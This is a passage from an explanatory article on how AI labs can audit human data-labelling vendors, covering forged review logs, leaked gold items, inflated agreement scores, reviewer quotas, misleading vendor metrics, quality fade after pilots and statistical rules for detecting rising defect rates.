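A made-up vendor shows how this could happen with a data batch. Failing an audit costs it $500,000, and it has four choices. It can skip the review of its batch. It can spend $20,000 reading only the riskiest tasks, which halves its chance of failing. It can skip the review and spend $50,000 on forged review logs and surface polish, which cuts the chance by 80%. Or it can do the full $80,000 review and be sure of passing. The table gives the expected cost of each, counting the possible $500,000:

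| Chance that an audit catches unreviewed work | Skip the review | Read the riskiest tasks | Skip it and forge the logs | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25,000 | $32,500 | $55,000 | $80,000 |
| 15% | $75,000 | $57,500 | $65,000 | $80,000 |
| 25% | $125,000 | $82,500 | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| 35% | $175,000 | $107,500 | $85,000 | $80,000 |

At 15% the vendor reads the riskiest tasks. When the lab audits harder and the chance reaches 25%, the vendor stops reading them and forges its logs. The full review becomes the cheapest choice only at about 30%. A modest increase in auditing therefore makes the data worse, and only a large increase improves it.

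The later version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* calls this the "backfiring condition" and shows that it holds whenever the supplier is likely to succeed in hiding. One remedy is to pay the supplier less. It then takes more care, because it has less to lose by failing and so less reason to hide. In the example, with a 25% audit chance, cutting the loss from $500,000 to $350,000 makes reading the riskiest tasks the cheapest choice again. Plambeck and Taylor also suggest that a buyer might do better by committing in advance to audit little.

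This conflicts with the earlier advice that a generous price gives a vendor something to protect, but both can be right. A generous price encourages careful work when failures are hard to hide and forgery when they are easy to hide. Penalties raise the same difficulty. Taylor listed them among his remedies in Newswise, but according to the later paper, even a penalty for deceiving an auditor can backfire.

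Taylor also recommends making hiding more expensive, which avoids the dilemma. If forging the logs cost the vendor $75,000 instead of $50,000, the vendor would choose the full review at a 25% audit chance. The paper presents a theoretical model, and its claim that the backfiring condition is common rests on anecdotes from manufacturing. Nobody has measured how much data vendors spend on looking good to auditors.

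Audits can also push activity to areas the auditor doesn't check. The Cato Institute summarises a study of public purchasing in Chile, where auditors examined auctions much more closely than direct contracts. The results are consistent with this design distorting how officials bought things. A lab that inspects only its most expensive tasks might likewise see its cheaper tasks get worse.

### Inspectors the vendor did not choose

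A lab can copy the Gujarat package fairly closely. The lab keeps a list of qualified inspectors, assigns one to each batch at random, and pays a flat fee high enough to cover careful reading. A second inspector then rereads a random fifth of the tasks without seeing the first inspector's marks. Inspectors should know that a fifth of the tasks are reread but not which ones, since they may read less carefully when they know a task won't be checked.

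Re-checking 40 tasks from the usual sample of 200 adds $1,800 to the $9,000 cost of the first inspection. If the sample contains ten defects and the first inspector passed them all, the re-check has about a 90% chance of including at least one. Careful inspectors miss some defects too, so the lab should add up each inspector's misses over several batches before it cuts anyone's pay or work.

A re-check won't find errors that neither inspector can recognize. Two accountants may both overlook an error that a tax specialist would catch, and neither can tell that a chatbot wrote a polished answer. The inspectors may also work for the vendor on other projects, or hope to. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks could never audit those plants. A lab can ask inspectors to declare any vendor that has paid them in the past year, though excluding inspectors on that basis may rule out nearly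 everyone in a narrow specialty.

Rotating inspectors is a weak safeguard if the vendor chooses the replacement. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant, but they still reported most plants as just below the pollution limit, because the plant also chose the next auditor. If the lab chooses the inspectors, rotation can still stop an inspector and a vendor's project lead from growing too friendly. But a new inspector who needs two days to learn a project's requirements costs $1,440 before she marks anything, and the lab loses the previous inspector's knowledge of how particular annotators write. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year where auditors have a lot to learn. For a data project, a reasonable compromise may be to change the inspector every few batches and have the old and new inspectors both check one batch.

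### The same tasks at a second vendor

A lab can also send some of the same questions to another vendor as an ordinary order, so neither vendor knows which tasks the lab will check. A specialist then compares the two answers to each question, without knowing which vendor supplied which, and picks the better one or calls them equal.

On a $500,000 batch of 5,000 tasks, having a second vendor repeat 200 tasks costs $20,000. Having a specialist compare the pairs, at half an hour each, costs another $9,000, for a total of about 6% of the batch's price. Suppose the specialist finds 150 pairs equally good and prefers the original vendor's work in only 17 of the other 50. If the vendors were equally good, a result that poor would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

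The comparison only ranks the vendors, so both could still be bad. If both vendors' annotators paste the questions into the same chatbot, their answers will match. The same contractor may also work for both vendors. Mixing in some answers by the lab's own experts helps, because two bad vendors will then both score worse than the experts. The second vendor also learns what the lab is working on, which matters to labs that left Scale over secrecy. The lab may therefore want to leave its most sensitive questions out of the comparison.

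### Working records as well as finished tasks

A vendor can polish a finished answer, but records of how people made it are harder to fake if they come from several systems and have to match. At Mercor, a mismatch between payments and bills reportedly exposed the overpayments on the Anthropic account. A lab could pick 30 delivered tasks and ask for their drafts, working times, review notes and payment entries within a day, leaving little time to forge them.

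Simple arithmetic can sometimes expose a false review log. Suppose the log records that a reviewer spent 30 minutes on each of 5,000 tasks, or 2,500 hours in total. If the payment records show eight reviewers working three 40-hour weeks, they had only 960 hours between them, or less than 12 minutes per task.

Going through 30 sets of records at 20 minutes each takes ten hours and costs $900, and the vendor will charge for its own time. The risk to annotators' privacy is a bigger concern. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that the lawsuits over the breach at Mercor also allege that the breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers. Plaintiffs claim that Mercor shared its monitoring data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. A lab should leave screenshots out of its audits. It can do most of these checks with times, drafts and payments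 alone, and can inspect them on the vendor's system without keeping copies.

Records still can't show whether an annotator used a chatbot on their phone, and a vendor that controls all of the systems can, with enough effort, forge consistent records. The lab can make forgery harder by asking a few annotators directly how long they worked and what they earned.

### A way for annotators to report problems

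Annotators often know about spam, impossible time limits and shared accounts long before an auditor does, but many can't tell the client lab because they don't know which lab it is. Reporting to the vendor can feel risky. The three former Mercor employees who spoke to Gazetteer SF asked for anonymity to avoid legal and reputational retaliation, and contractors without a salary have even less protection.

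Taylor proposed hotlines for factory workers, and annotators could have a similar one without learning the client's name. The lab could put a link in the task instructions to a form run by an independent firm. Annotators would enter the task's code and describe the problem, and the firm would pass on the report without the annotator's name. The contract should say that using the form doesn't break the confidentiality terms, and that the vendor must pay for careful work already done even if a report leads the lab to cancel the project. Otherwise the reporter and all her colleagues could lose their income because of an honest report.

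Reading 100 reports a month at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours and cost $2,000 at $60 an hour, plus the independent firm's fee. Following up on the serious ones costs more. Many reports will be about pay, and the lab should read those too, since pay can affect quality.

Some reports from annotators will be mistaken or malicious, particularly if annotators compete for tasks, so a report should lead to an inspection, never directly to a ban. On a project with only ten people, the vendor may guess who complained. The lab can make this harder by inspecting several batches at once, not only the reported one. A reporting channel will also miss schemes that benefit everyone involved, such as account rental. No published study appears to have tested such a channel in the data trade.

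### Who signs for the batch

Independent inspectors achieve little if a manager with a deadline can ignore them. The lab can let someone outside the team that needs the data decide whether to accept each batch, and require a written reason whenever anyone overrules the inspectors. But an outsider who isn't affected by delays may refuse batches over minor flaws, so the data manager needs a way to appeal.

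If the vendor delivers three weeks before the training run, the lab can refuse a batch and still have time for a corrected one. A lab racing its competitors will be reluctant to add three weeks to every order. Where the vendor's contract includes a later quality check, the lab can also use the results to appraise the manager who accepted the data, so that a bad batch she accepted in May still counts in November. None of this will help if the head of the lab wants the run to start on time whatever the inspectors find.

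## Reading the quality figures a vendor reports

Most vendors send quality figures with each batch, and a data manager with a deadline may look at little else. A report might give 96% accuracy, agreement of 0.85 and 97% acceptance at first review, and all three figures can be correct even when the batch is bad.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on auditing in British universities, contains the better-known wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

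*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four ways, classified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, that a measure can become misleading when people rely on it. Every figure is partly luck, so choosing the vendor with the highest one partly selects for luck. If ten vendors each get 85% of answers right overall and a lab tests each on 100 tasks, the best score will probably be about 90%. A figure can also stop reflecting quality at extreme values, as when annotators agree perfectly because they are copying. A vendor can raise the figure by changing something that doesn't affect quality, such as how well annotators know the test. Finally, somebody can set out to deceive the buyer.

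These are the usual figures:

| Figure | Formula | What the lab can learn if nobody games it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold accuracy | gold items answered correctly ÷ gold items answered | How often annotators are right on similar tasks |
| Inter-annotator agreement | pairs of answers that match ÷ pairs compared, often corrected for chance | Whether annotators understand the task in the same way |
| First-pass acceptance | tasks approved at the first review ÷ tasks reviewed | How much work is good before anyone corrects it |
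| Rework rate | tasks sent back at least once ÷ tasks submitted | How much correcting the work needs |
| Time per task | working time ÷ finished tasks | Whether people have time to do the task properly |
| Share of experts | tasks done by people with the agreed qualification ÷ all tasks | Whether the lab is getting the people it pays for |

### Gold items that everybody knows

A gold item, or hidden test question, only works while annotators can't recognise it. Suppose they recognise four gold items in five and answer those correctly, but get 70% of everything else right. Their accuracy on gold items is then 94% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7).

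Gold items leak because there are few of them. If 200 annotators each answer 30 gold items from a pool of 50, the average item goes to 120 people, while an ordinary task may go to only one. Ten annotators who compare notes will have seen a typical gold item about six times between them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini automated this comparison with a browser plug-in and a shared server that worked out which tasks were probably gold. Randomising the gold items or generating them by computer did not stop the attack.

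In the experiment, workers with the plug-in spent more time on the suspected gold items but didn't neglect the others, so overall quality rose. A group that wanted to submit spam could use the same tool to decide which tasks to do properly.

A vendor that holds the answers can leak them even more easily, for instance by using gold items as training examples. Nobody on its side has much reason to complain about the inflated scores that result. *AVeCQ* (2023), which proposes a crowdsourcing system where workers verify their own quality scores, points out that workers will protest a score that is too low but not one that is too high.

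The lab can check for a leak by adding gold items the vendor has never seen. If annotators score 94% on the old items and 70% on 200 answers to new ones, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Annotators can also game the pass mark without recognising any of the test questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai et al., 2025) models a company that pays a bonus to annotators who pass a gold test, and an annotator who chooses how hard to work. Suppose she needs 80 out of 100 to pass. If she is careful and right 95% of the time, she is almost certain to pass. If she eases off and is right 85% of the time, she still passes about 93% of the time, so her expected loss on a $50 bonus is a little over $3.

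A longer test lets her work closer to the pass mark. With 400 items and the same 80% pass mark, she can drop to 83% and still pass about 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues show that effort falls towards the pass mark as the test gets longer, unless the company adjusts the test. A lab should therefore set the pass mark at the quality it wants, because people who calculate like this will tend to do only the quality of work needed to pass.

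They conclude that gold items need near-certain answers and should look like ordinary tasks. To find suitable preference comparisons, they used a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and picked the comparisons with the most confident predictions. On most of six public datasets, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched human choices more than 90% of the time.

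They then tested 90 people on Prolific with either these realistic gold items or obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared how accurately people who got every gold item right and people who missed at least one did ordinary tasks. The gap was larger with the realistic items. This suggests that realistic items are better at identifying careless people, although the sample was small.

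Items whose answers are certain also tend to be easy. A score of 98% on them shows that annotators were paying attention, but it is weak evidence of how well they judge the hard comparisons for which the lab needs people. An annotator who asks a chatbot will probably pass too, since a model chose items that are easy for models to answer.

Gold items suit open-ended writing even less. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments and a checklist* (2021) notes that such work may need manual checks afterwards. If a vendor reports gold accuracy on a project to write legal memos, the lab should ask which questions that figure is based on.

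### Perfect agreement, 70% accuracy

When two people answer the same questions, they will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of tasks on which the two annotators agree. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their usual mix of answers but answered independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

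Suppose two annotators judge whether 100 answers are acceptable. Both say yes to 55, both say no to 25, only the first says yes to 5, and only the second says yes to 15. They agree on 80 of the 100, so *P*ₒ is 0.80. The first says yes 60% of the time and the second 70%, so *P*ₑ is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

Suppose that two annotators paste 1,000 yes-or-no questions into the same chatbot and submit its answers, half of which are yes and 300 of which are wrong. Their answers always match, so *P*ₒ is 1. *P*ₑ is 0.5, so kappa is (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 1, even though their accuracy is only 70%.

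Two honest annotators who are each right 85% of the time, and who make mistakes independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 74.5% of the questions (0.85² + 0.15²). That level of agreement gives them a kappa of 0.49. A lab that used kappa to choose between this pair and a pair who copied their answers would choose the pair who copied.

Shared mistakes can expose copying. On questions with four possible answers, the two honest annotators would pick the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time if their mistakes were spread evenly. If a specialist grades 100 such questions, the honest pair should therefore share about one wrong answer and the copiers about 30. Real mistakes cluster on tempting answers, so honest pairs will share more than one, but honest mistakes alone would be a poor explanation for 30.

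Scoring annotators by agreement can also give the most accurate one the lowest score. Suppose a careful annotator joins the two copiers on the yes-or-no questions, and the vendor scores everyone against the majority, which the copiers always decide. If she is right 85% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, she disagrees with the copiers on 36% of the questions and is right in about 71% of those disagreements. Her score is 64% and theirs is 100%. If the vendor removes everyone below 70%, she is removed, and average agreement between pairs of annotators rises from 76% to 100%.

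This can happen without chatbots on questions of taste or judgement. Annotators who hold an honest minority view lose work for it, and those who remain learn to guess what most people will say. The lab can check for this by asking the vendor for the answers of annotators it removed, and having a specialist read a sample of the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer.

A low kappa isn't always a sign of bad work either. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies as unsafe, but have only 10 of those replies in common. They agree on 920 replies, or 92%, yet kappa is only 0.16, because people who call nearly everything safe will mostly agree by chance. The figure the lab needs depends on what it is buying. If it wants to find unsafe replies, kappa is the better warning.

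Percentage agreement and kappa can differ widely. In an extreme case from *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters scoring medical records agreed 97% of the time on one item, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.027. On five other items they gave the same answer throughout, so the researchers couldn't estimate kappa. *Assessing human–nature connection*, which tests a tool for rating wetlands, reports both measures because critics think percentage agreement overstates agreement and kappa understates it. A vendor that reports only one may have picked the more flattering figure, so the lab should ask for the counts behind it.

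### Reviewers with a quota

A first-pass acceptance rate is accurate only if reviewers reject bad work. Suppose a reviewer must finish 100 tasks in an eight-hour day, and reading one properly takes 20 minutes. She can read 15 properly and give the other 85 two minutes each. If 20% of tasks are defective and she notices defects only in those she reads properly, she rejects three tasks. The vendor then reports 97% first-pass acceptance, when reading every task properly would have given 80%.

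The rework rate then looks excellent too, because the reviewer sent back only three tasks. A lab that treats the two figures as independent evidence of quality is counting the same lax review twice. A vendor can also lower the rework rate by discarding bad tasks instead of returning them, or by having reviewers fix mistakes themselves. Both practices may produce good data, but they hide how weak the original work was.

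Planted defects can test the vendor's reviewers as well as the lab's inspectors. A reviewer who approves 97% of tasks and catches 18 of 20 planted defects is probably reviewing good work. If she catches only three, her approval rate is not evidence that the work is good. Logged review times also help, because 85 approvals at two minutes each suggest that a reviewer is rushing.

### Averages and denominators

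An average time of 40 minutes per task can come from an annotator who spends about 40 minutes on each, or from one who finishes half of them in five minutes each and leaves the rest open for 75 minutes each while doing something else. The lab needs the time for each task to tell the difference. It can then check whether harder questions take longer, as they usually do in honest work, and compare the times with those of its own specialists.

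*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of methods, describes systems that record how people behave during a task and use the records to predict errors and likely cheating. These predictions can help a lab choose whose work to read, but annotators will probably change their behaviour if they learn what the software measures.

The share of experts a vendor reports depends on whether it counts people or tasks. Suppose 80 experts each do 20 tasks and 20 generalists each do 120. Experts make up 80% of the people but do 1,600 of the 4,000 tasks, or 40%. The vendor can also loosen its definition of an expert, from practising accountants to anyone with a business degree. If each task carries a permanent annotator code, the lab can calculate the share itself, using the definition in the contract.

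Doing easy tasks first raises several of these figures at once. Suppose an order contains 6,000 easy tasks, on which annotators do acceptable work 98% of the time, and 4,000 hard ones, on which they do acceptable work 80% of the time. The rate for the whole order should be 90.8%. If annotators can choose their tasks, the first 5,000 may all be easy, and the vendor reports 98% just when the lab is deciding whether to extend the contract. The rate for the remaining 5,000 is then 83.6%.

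The lab can keep easy tasks from inflating the vendor's quality figures by deciding the order in which tasks go out, or by rating each task's difficulty beforehand and asking for separate figures for each difficulty level. It should also ask for a list of tasks that annotators opened and skipped.

### "Record highs"

In September 2025, Foody said on a podcast that Scale had "lost the focus on product, on scaling quality". Scale responded in Business Insider that its data quality metrics were "at record highs".

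Scale's statement may well have been true, but an outsider can't test it without knowing which metrics Scale meant, how it calculated them and who marked the answers. A "record" is relative to Scale's own past, which included the spam on the Bulba programme. The labs that received the data haven't published their own figures.

The record could also have come from a change in customers. By then Google and OpenAI were leaving, and TechCrunch reported that Scale had laid off 200 people in its data-labelling business in July. Suppose a vendor gets 40% of its work from demanding clients, who accept 80% of tasks at first review, and the rest from clients who accept 95%. Its overall acceptance rate is 89%. If the demanding clients leave, the rate rises to a record 95%, although nobody's work has improved. There is no evidence that this happened at Scale, but its statement doesn't rule it out.

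Scale AI's careers page makes an even vaguer claim, that its annotation products "deliver world-class accuracy". The company's sales aren't enough to test that claim. Forbes reports that revenue rose to just under $1 billion in 2025, but also that Scale's new chief executive, Jason Droege, had shifted investment away from labelling towards helping large organisations build AI applications.

Foody's figure for Mercor's average pay, $95 an hour, has similar problems. If a third of Mercor's paid hours were at the $21 rate of the large Musen project, the rest would have to average $132. Workers on the $16 project that followed told Business Insider that some contractors had earned as much as $60 on earlier projects, well below the claimed average. Foody may have averaged over projects rather than hours, or counted only experts.

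### Figures that are harder to raise

The simplest improvement is for the client lab to calculate the figures itself. To do this, it needs every answer annotators submitted, including rejected ones, with the annotator's code, the time and the reviewer's decision. If the lab numbers the tasks before sending them out, it can see which ones are missing. The vendor can still supply false records, but it can no longer choose the formula or the denominator.

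The lab should also choose the gold items and replace them often. How many it needs depends on how it uses them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb of the square root of the number of labels a person provides. That is 50 gold items for someone who labels 2,500 items, but only 10 for someone who labels 100, and an annotator who gets eight of those 10 right could be excellent or poor. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens and up to a hundred, which would be a large part of a small job.

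Replacing gold items costs money too. In the earlier project, 200 annotators gave 30 gold answers each, or 6,000 answers. If the lab shows each item to only five people, it needs 1,200 items. At half an hour per item from a specialist paid $90 an hour, that costs $54,000, against $2,250 for the pool of 50 that leaked. The lab can save some of this by taking tasks its inspectors have read and approved and using them as gold items for other annotators. It can also send some ordinary tasks to several people, so that annotators can't recognize a test by the fact that a task is repeated.

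Several figures together are harder to game than one, if the trick that raises one lowers another. Approving everything raises first-pass acceptance but lowers the share of planted defects that reviewers catch. Copying a chatbot raises agreement but lowers accuracy on questions that chatbots get wrong. The lab should keep these figures separate and set a minimum for each. If it averaged agreement and accuracy, two annotators who copied a chatbot could score 85% (100% agreement and 70% accuracy), while two who worked honestly scored about 80% (74.5% and 85%). Tying large bonuses to the figures would also pull effort away from work the figures don't measure, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model of pay.

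A test on the trained model is the hardest for a vendor to game, provided that the lab keeps the test questions secret. The lab can run an ablation on each batch with a small model to save compute. After about ten batches, it can see whether batches with better reported figures also improved the model more. If they didn't, the figures aren't measuring what the lab needs. Data that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the lab should occasionally repeat the test at a larger size. This method can't assess individual annotators because, as Liu and colleagues point out, labs train on a mixture of data from many sources.

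### Why flawed figures can still be worth having

Vendor figures may still be useful, because gold items seem to help even when they are imperfect. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) cites earlier research in which they improved workers' performance, but notes that they are costly to make and use up paid work. In the experiment by Checco and colleagues, quality improved even though workers knew which items were probably gold.

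How far a lab can trust a high figure depends on the kind of error it contains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher figure still indicates better work on average. For example, if true quality and the errors both typically vary by five points, a vendor that reports ten points above the average is probably about five points better than average. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, a higher figure among the top scores can indicate worse work.

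Leaked gold items could easily produce errors of that kind. Suppose 97 annotators have true accuracies between 75% and 95%, and their gold scores are within a few points of those. Three others are right only 60% of the time but have memorised the gold items and score 100%. If the lab rewards the top three scorers, it will be rewarding the three worst annotators. If it rereads the work of the bottom 20 scorers, it will still find many of the weaker honest annotators, because people rarely cheat to lower a figure. Low figures are therefore more useful than high ones, although a low agreement score may belong to an honest annotator whose judgments differ from the majority's.

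A flattering figure can do more harm than no figure if it leads the lab to inspect less. Suppose a lab reads 50 tasks instead of 200 because the vendor reported 97% accuracy, and allows at most one defect in the sample instead of five. Its chance of accepting a batch with 5% defects then rises from 6% to about 28%.

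## Watching for decline after a good start

A lab may also inspect a vendor's work less because the first batches were good, and later batches may be worse. Buyers of factory goods call this decline quality fade. Paul Midler, whose firm helped American and European companies manage suppliers in China, defined it in his 2007 article *Quality Fade* as a supplier's "deliberate and secret habit of widening profit margins" by using worse materials.

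### How a supplier cheapens a product

The factory makes a good first sample to win the order, then puts a little less of what the buyer is paying for into each later production run. One American company designed a system of aluminium parts to hold up tons of concrete on building sites, and it knew exactly what each part should weigh. Its supplier used less metal anyway, and by the time the shortfall was discovered, one part weighed less than 90% of what it should have. Midler doesn't say how quickly the weight fell. If the factory had cut the metal by 1% with each order, each delivery would have weighed only 1% less than the one before, and the part would have fallen below 90% after 11 cuts.

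Another American company had been importing beauty products for more than a year when their cardboard boxes began to collapse. The supplier blamed its own suppliers for switching to weaker boxes.

By that stage, the buyer usually finds it hard to leave. Finding and training a new supplier takes a long time, and the current one can answer complaints by raising its prices or threatening to stop deliveries. An importer will almost certainly lose business if a delivery is late, while a product failure is unlikely, so many importers accept an apology and carry on. Factories also risk little damage to their reputation, because importers hide the names of good suppliers from competitors, much as AI labs do. According to a review of Midler's book *Poorly Made in China* by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the factories often raise their prices at the same time.

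Midler's evidence is anecdotes from his own work, and he doesn't estimate how many suppliers behave this way. He also generalises freely about Chinese factories. Studebaker (2007) argued in *Quality fade a growing problem in Western manufacturing* that the problem isn't limited to China.

### Milk that passed its protein test

Sometimes a product gets worse while its test results stay the same. In September 2008, investigators in China traced kidney stones in babies to melamine, an industrial chemical, in infant formula. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) explains that people at milk-collecting stations had added melamine to diluted milk to make the milk appear higher in protein.

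The usual protein tests, Kjeldahl and Dumas, measure total nitrogen. According to *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening of Melamine* (2026), they can't distinguish nitrogen in protein from nitrogen in other compounds, and melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. Laboratories estimate the protein in milk by multiplying its nitrogen by about 6.4, so one gram of melamine registers as roughly four grams of protein. If a litre of milk contains 32 grams of protein and somebody replaces a tenth of the milk with water, the protein falls to about 29 grams, but adding three-quarters of a gram of melamine brings the reading back to 32.

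Parents complained to Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, as early as December 2007. Sanlu detected melamine in its products in June 2008 but didn't tell the local government until August. By December 2008, the Chinese health ministry had confirmed 294,000 cases and six deaths.

Nobody knows when the contamination began, so this may not have been a gradual decline. But a buyer who repeated the protein test every week would have seen normal results throughout. A lab that relies on agreement between annotators could miss a problem in the same way if the annotators start copying from a chatbot, because their answers may still agree. The lab should change some of its checks from time to time.

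### How well the comparison fits training data

A data vendor, like a factory, has reason to make its first sample a good one. Suppose a lab orders a two-week pilot of 300 one-hour tasks. Eight people working 20 hours a week can do it, and the vendor will probably choose its best eight. If the main order is for 2,000 such tasks a week, the vendor needs 100 people, at least 92 of whom didn't work on the pilot. Even an honest vendor will struggle to find 92 more people as good as its best eight.

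A dishonest vendor can make the pilot look even better. Midler describes a soap supplier that sent ten samples to a laboratory, saw nine fail and showed its American customer only the one that passed. If each sample has a 10% chance of passing, a supplier that sends ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass. A data vendor could have several teams answer the pilot questions and deliver only the best set.

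Once the vendor has the main order, it can replace specialists with cheaper people a few at a time, or pass some tasks to a firm the lab hasn't approved. If the lab pays per task, giving a tenth of the 2,000 hour-long weekly tasks to people who earn $60 an hour instead of $90 saves the vendor $6,000 a week, and the lab may not notice any difference.

Dependence on the supplier is probably a smaller problem for labs than for Midler's importers. Google's contracts with Scale reportedly let Google move its work elsewhere quickly, which few of those importers could have done. But a lab that relies on its vendor to design rubrics and simulated environments will find it harder to leave than one that only buys ratings.

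Labs also have an advantage over importers, because they can keep everything a vendor delivers and inspect it again later with a better inspector or a new detector. Midler describes a supplier that hid plywood from a rejected load among good sheets in later shipments, knowing that warehouse workers had no time to examine every sheet. A lab can keep the tasks it rejects and use software to check every new delivery for them. But if the lab finds bad tasks only after training on them, deleting them doesn't change the model.

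Labs have a harder time telling whether quality has changed. The correct weight of an aluminium part can stay the same for years, but a lab may change its instructions every week, so an answer that met Monday's rubric may fail Friday's. A rising defect rate could therefore result from the lab's own changes. The importer also discovered the problem with its boxes when they collapsed, whereas the harm from bad training data appears only in a trained model.

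### Projects that changed after they started

No published report establishes that a data vendor deliberately let quality decline after a pilot, but several describe changes that could lower quality. Josh Dzieza's interviewees, for example, reported falling pay. Nolan's *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People* describes Mercor cutting the rate for the same tasks from $30 to $16 an hour.

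Mercor's move from the Musen project to the similar but lower-paid Nova fits this pattern. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, two people who received the offer said Mercor justified the lower rate by promising "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours. Because Nova had a new name, a client lab might have treated it as a new project and lost track of earlier quality. A lab should keep one quality record for each kind of task, whatever the vendor calls the project.

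Dzieza interviewed a retail specialist whose job was to write questions that an AI model would get wrong. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked chatbots to help her write the questions, and used another chatbot to make the result sound more human. This is the most direct account of a worker changing how she worked as conditions got worse, but it comes from one person and doesn't show whether her finished questions were worse or whether the vendor knew.

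People in the industry gave Dzieza an explanation for such cuts that doesn't involve deceit. A lab often pauses an order to see how the first batch affects its model, then asks for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's original cost estimate is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or rushes workers.

After the workforce tripled on the project that bianet described, at least two-thirds of its members were new, and the freelancer left after a little over two months. But the client itself had cut the time per task, so any decline that followed was not the secret cost-cutting that Midler described.

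Vendors also lose their own staff. Former Mercor employees told Gazetteer SF that the company constantly restructured its teams and had fired scores of people without notice. One said at least three new hires had quit within a week. Mercor said it based such decisions on performance and on business and customer needs. A client lab can lose the only project manager who understood its requirements, even if every annotator stays.

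These reports contain neither defect rates from before and after the change nor evidence that the vendor's managers expected the decline and hid it from the client. Showing that the decline was deliberate would require both.

### Comparing new work with the pilot

If quality falls a little each week, a lab that compares each delivery with the previous one may never notice. It should compare new work with the pilot instead, so it needs to keep the pilot's tasks, instructions, annotators' codes and inspectors' marks.

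A pilot gives only a rough idea of a vendor's usual defect rate. If inspectors find six defects in 300 tasks, the rate is 2%, but the team's long-run rate could be between about 0.7% and 4.3%. The lab can narrow this range by also reading 700 tasks that the same people did in the first weeks of the main order. If it finds 20 defects in the 1,000 tasks, the range shrinks to about 1.2% to 3.1%. At $45 per task for an inspector's time, the extra reading costs $31,500.

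The lab can also resend some of the pilot questions with their original instructions, mixed in with new questions, and have a specialist compare the old and new answers blind, as with a second vendor. Suppose she compares 40 pairs, calls ten equal and prefers the old answer in 21 of the other 30. If quality hadn't changed, she would prefer the old answer in 21 or more of those 30 only about 2% of the time. At $100 per task, plus half an hour of the specialist's time per pair, the check costs $5,800.

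A vendor that recognises a repeated pilot question could resubmit its old answer, so the lab should check new answers against the pilot answers. It should also reuse each question only once. A pilot of 300 questions is enough for seven rounds of 40.

Inspectors can change too, becoming stricter with experience or more lenient when they are tired. The lab can check for this by hiding old tasks in the weekly sample. If an inspector faulted 10 of 100 tasks in January and faults 20 of the same tasks in June, under the same instructions, the inspector has become stricter.

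### Counting defects over several weeks

Suppose the vendor delivers 2,000 tasks a week and the lab reads a random 100 of them, at a cost of $4,500. The vendor's defect rate then rises from 2% to 4%. The lab should expect about two defects per sample before the rise and four after it, a difference that chance can easily hide. If the lab raises an alarm at five or more defects, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of weeks before the rise and detect the problem in only 37% of weeks after it.

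If the lab pools the samples from five weeks, it has 500 tasks and should expect ten defects at the old rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm at 16 defects also goes off about 5% of the time when the rate hasn't risen, but it catches the rise about 85% of the time. Pooling helps because the difference between the expected counts grows faster than the random variation in the count. With 100 tasks, the difference is two defects and the count typically varies by about 1.4. With 500 tasks, the difference is ten and the count varies by about 3.1.

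Checking each week separately for five weeks doesn't work as well:

| Rule over five weeks | Chance of a false alarm at 2% defects | Chance of catching a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more defects in total | 5% | 85% |
| 5 or more defects in any single week | 23% | 90% |
| 6 or more defects in any single week | 8% | 70% |

Pooling takes time, however. In five weeks at 4% defects, the vendor delivers 400 defective tasks instead of 200, and the extra 200 cost the lab $20,000 at $100 each. Reading 500 tasks every week would catch the rise sooner but cost an extra $18,000 a week, so waiting is cheaper for a rise this small. The lab should also set a weekly limit to catch big jumps faster. An alarm at seven defects in one week would be a false alarm less than once in 200 weeks, and it would catch a jump to 10% defects in 88% of weeks.

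These figures assume the rise happens just before the five weeks begin. If it happens after the first two weeks, the expected total is only 16 and the chance of an alarm falls to a little over half. The lab will then probably catch the rise in the next five weeks.

A vendor whose work hasn't changed still has about a 38% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in ten five-week periods. The lab should therefore respond to an alarm by reading another 500 stored tasks from the same five weeks, rather than by demanding a refund. If it acts only when both samples contain 16 or more defects, the chance of accusing an unchanged vendor in any one period falls to about 0.2%, and it still catches the rise 72% of the time.

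### Finding the cause

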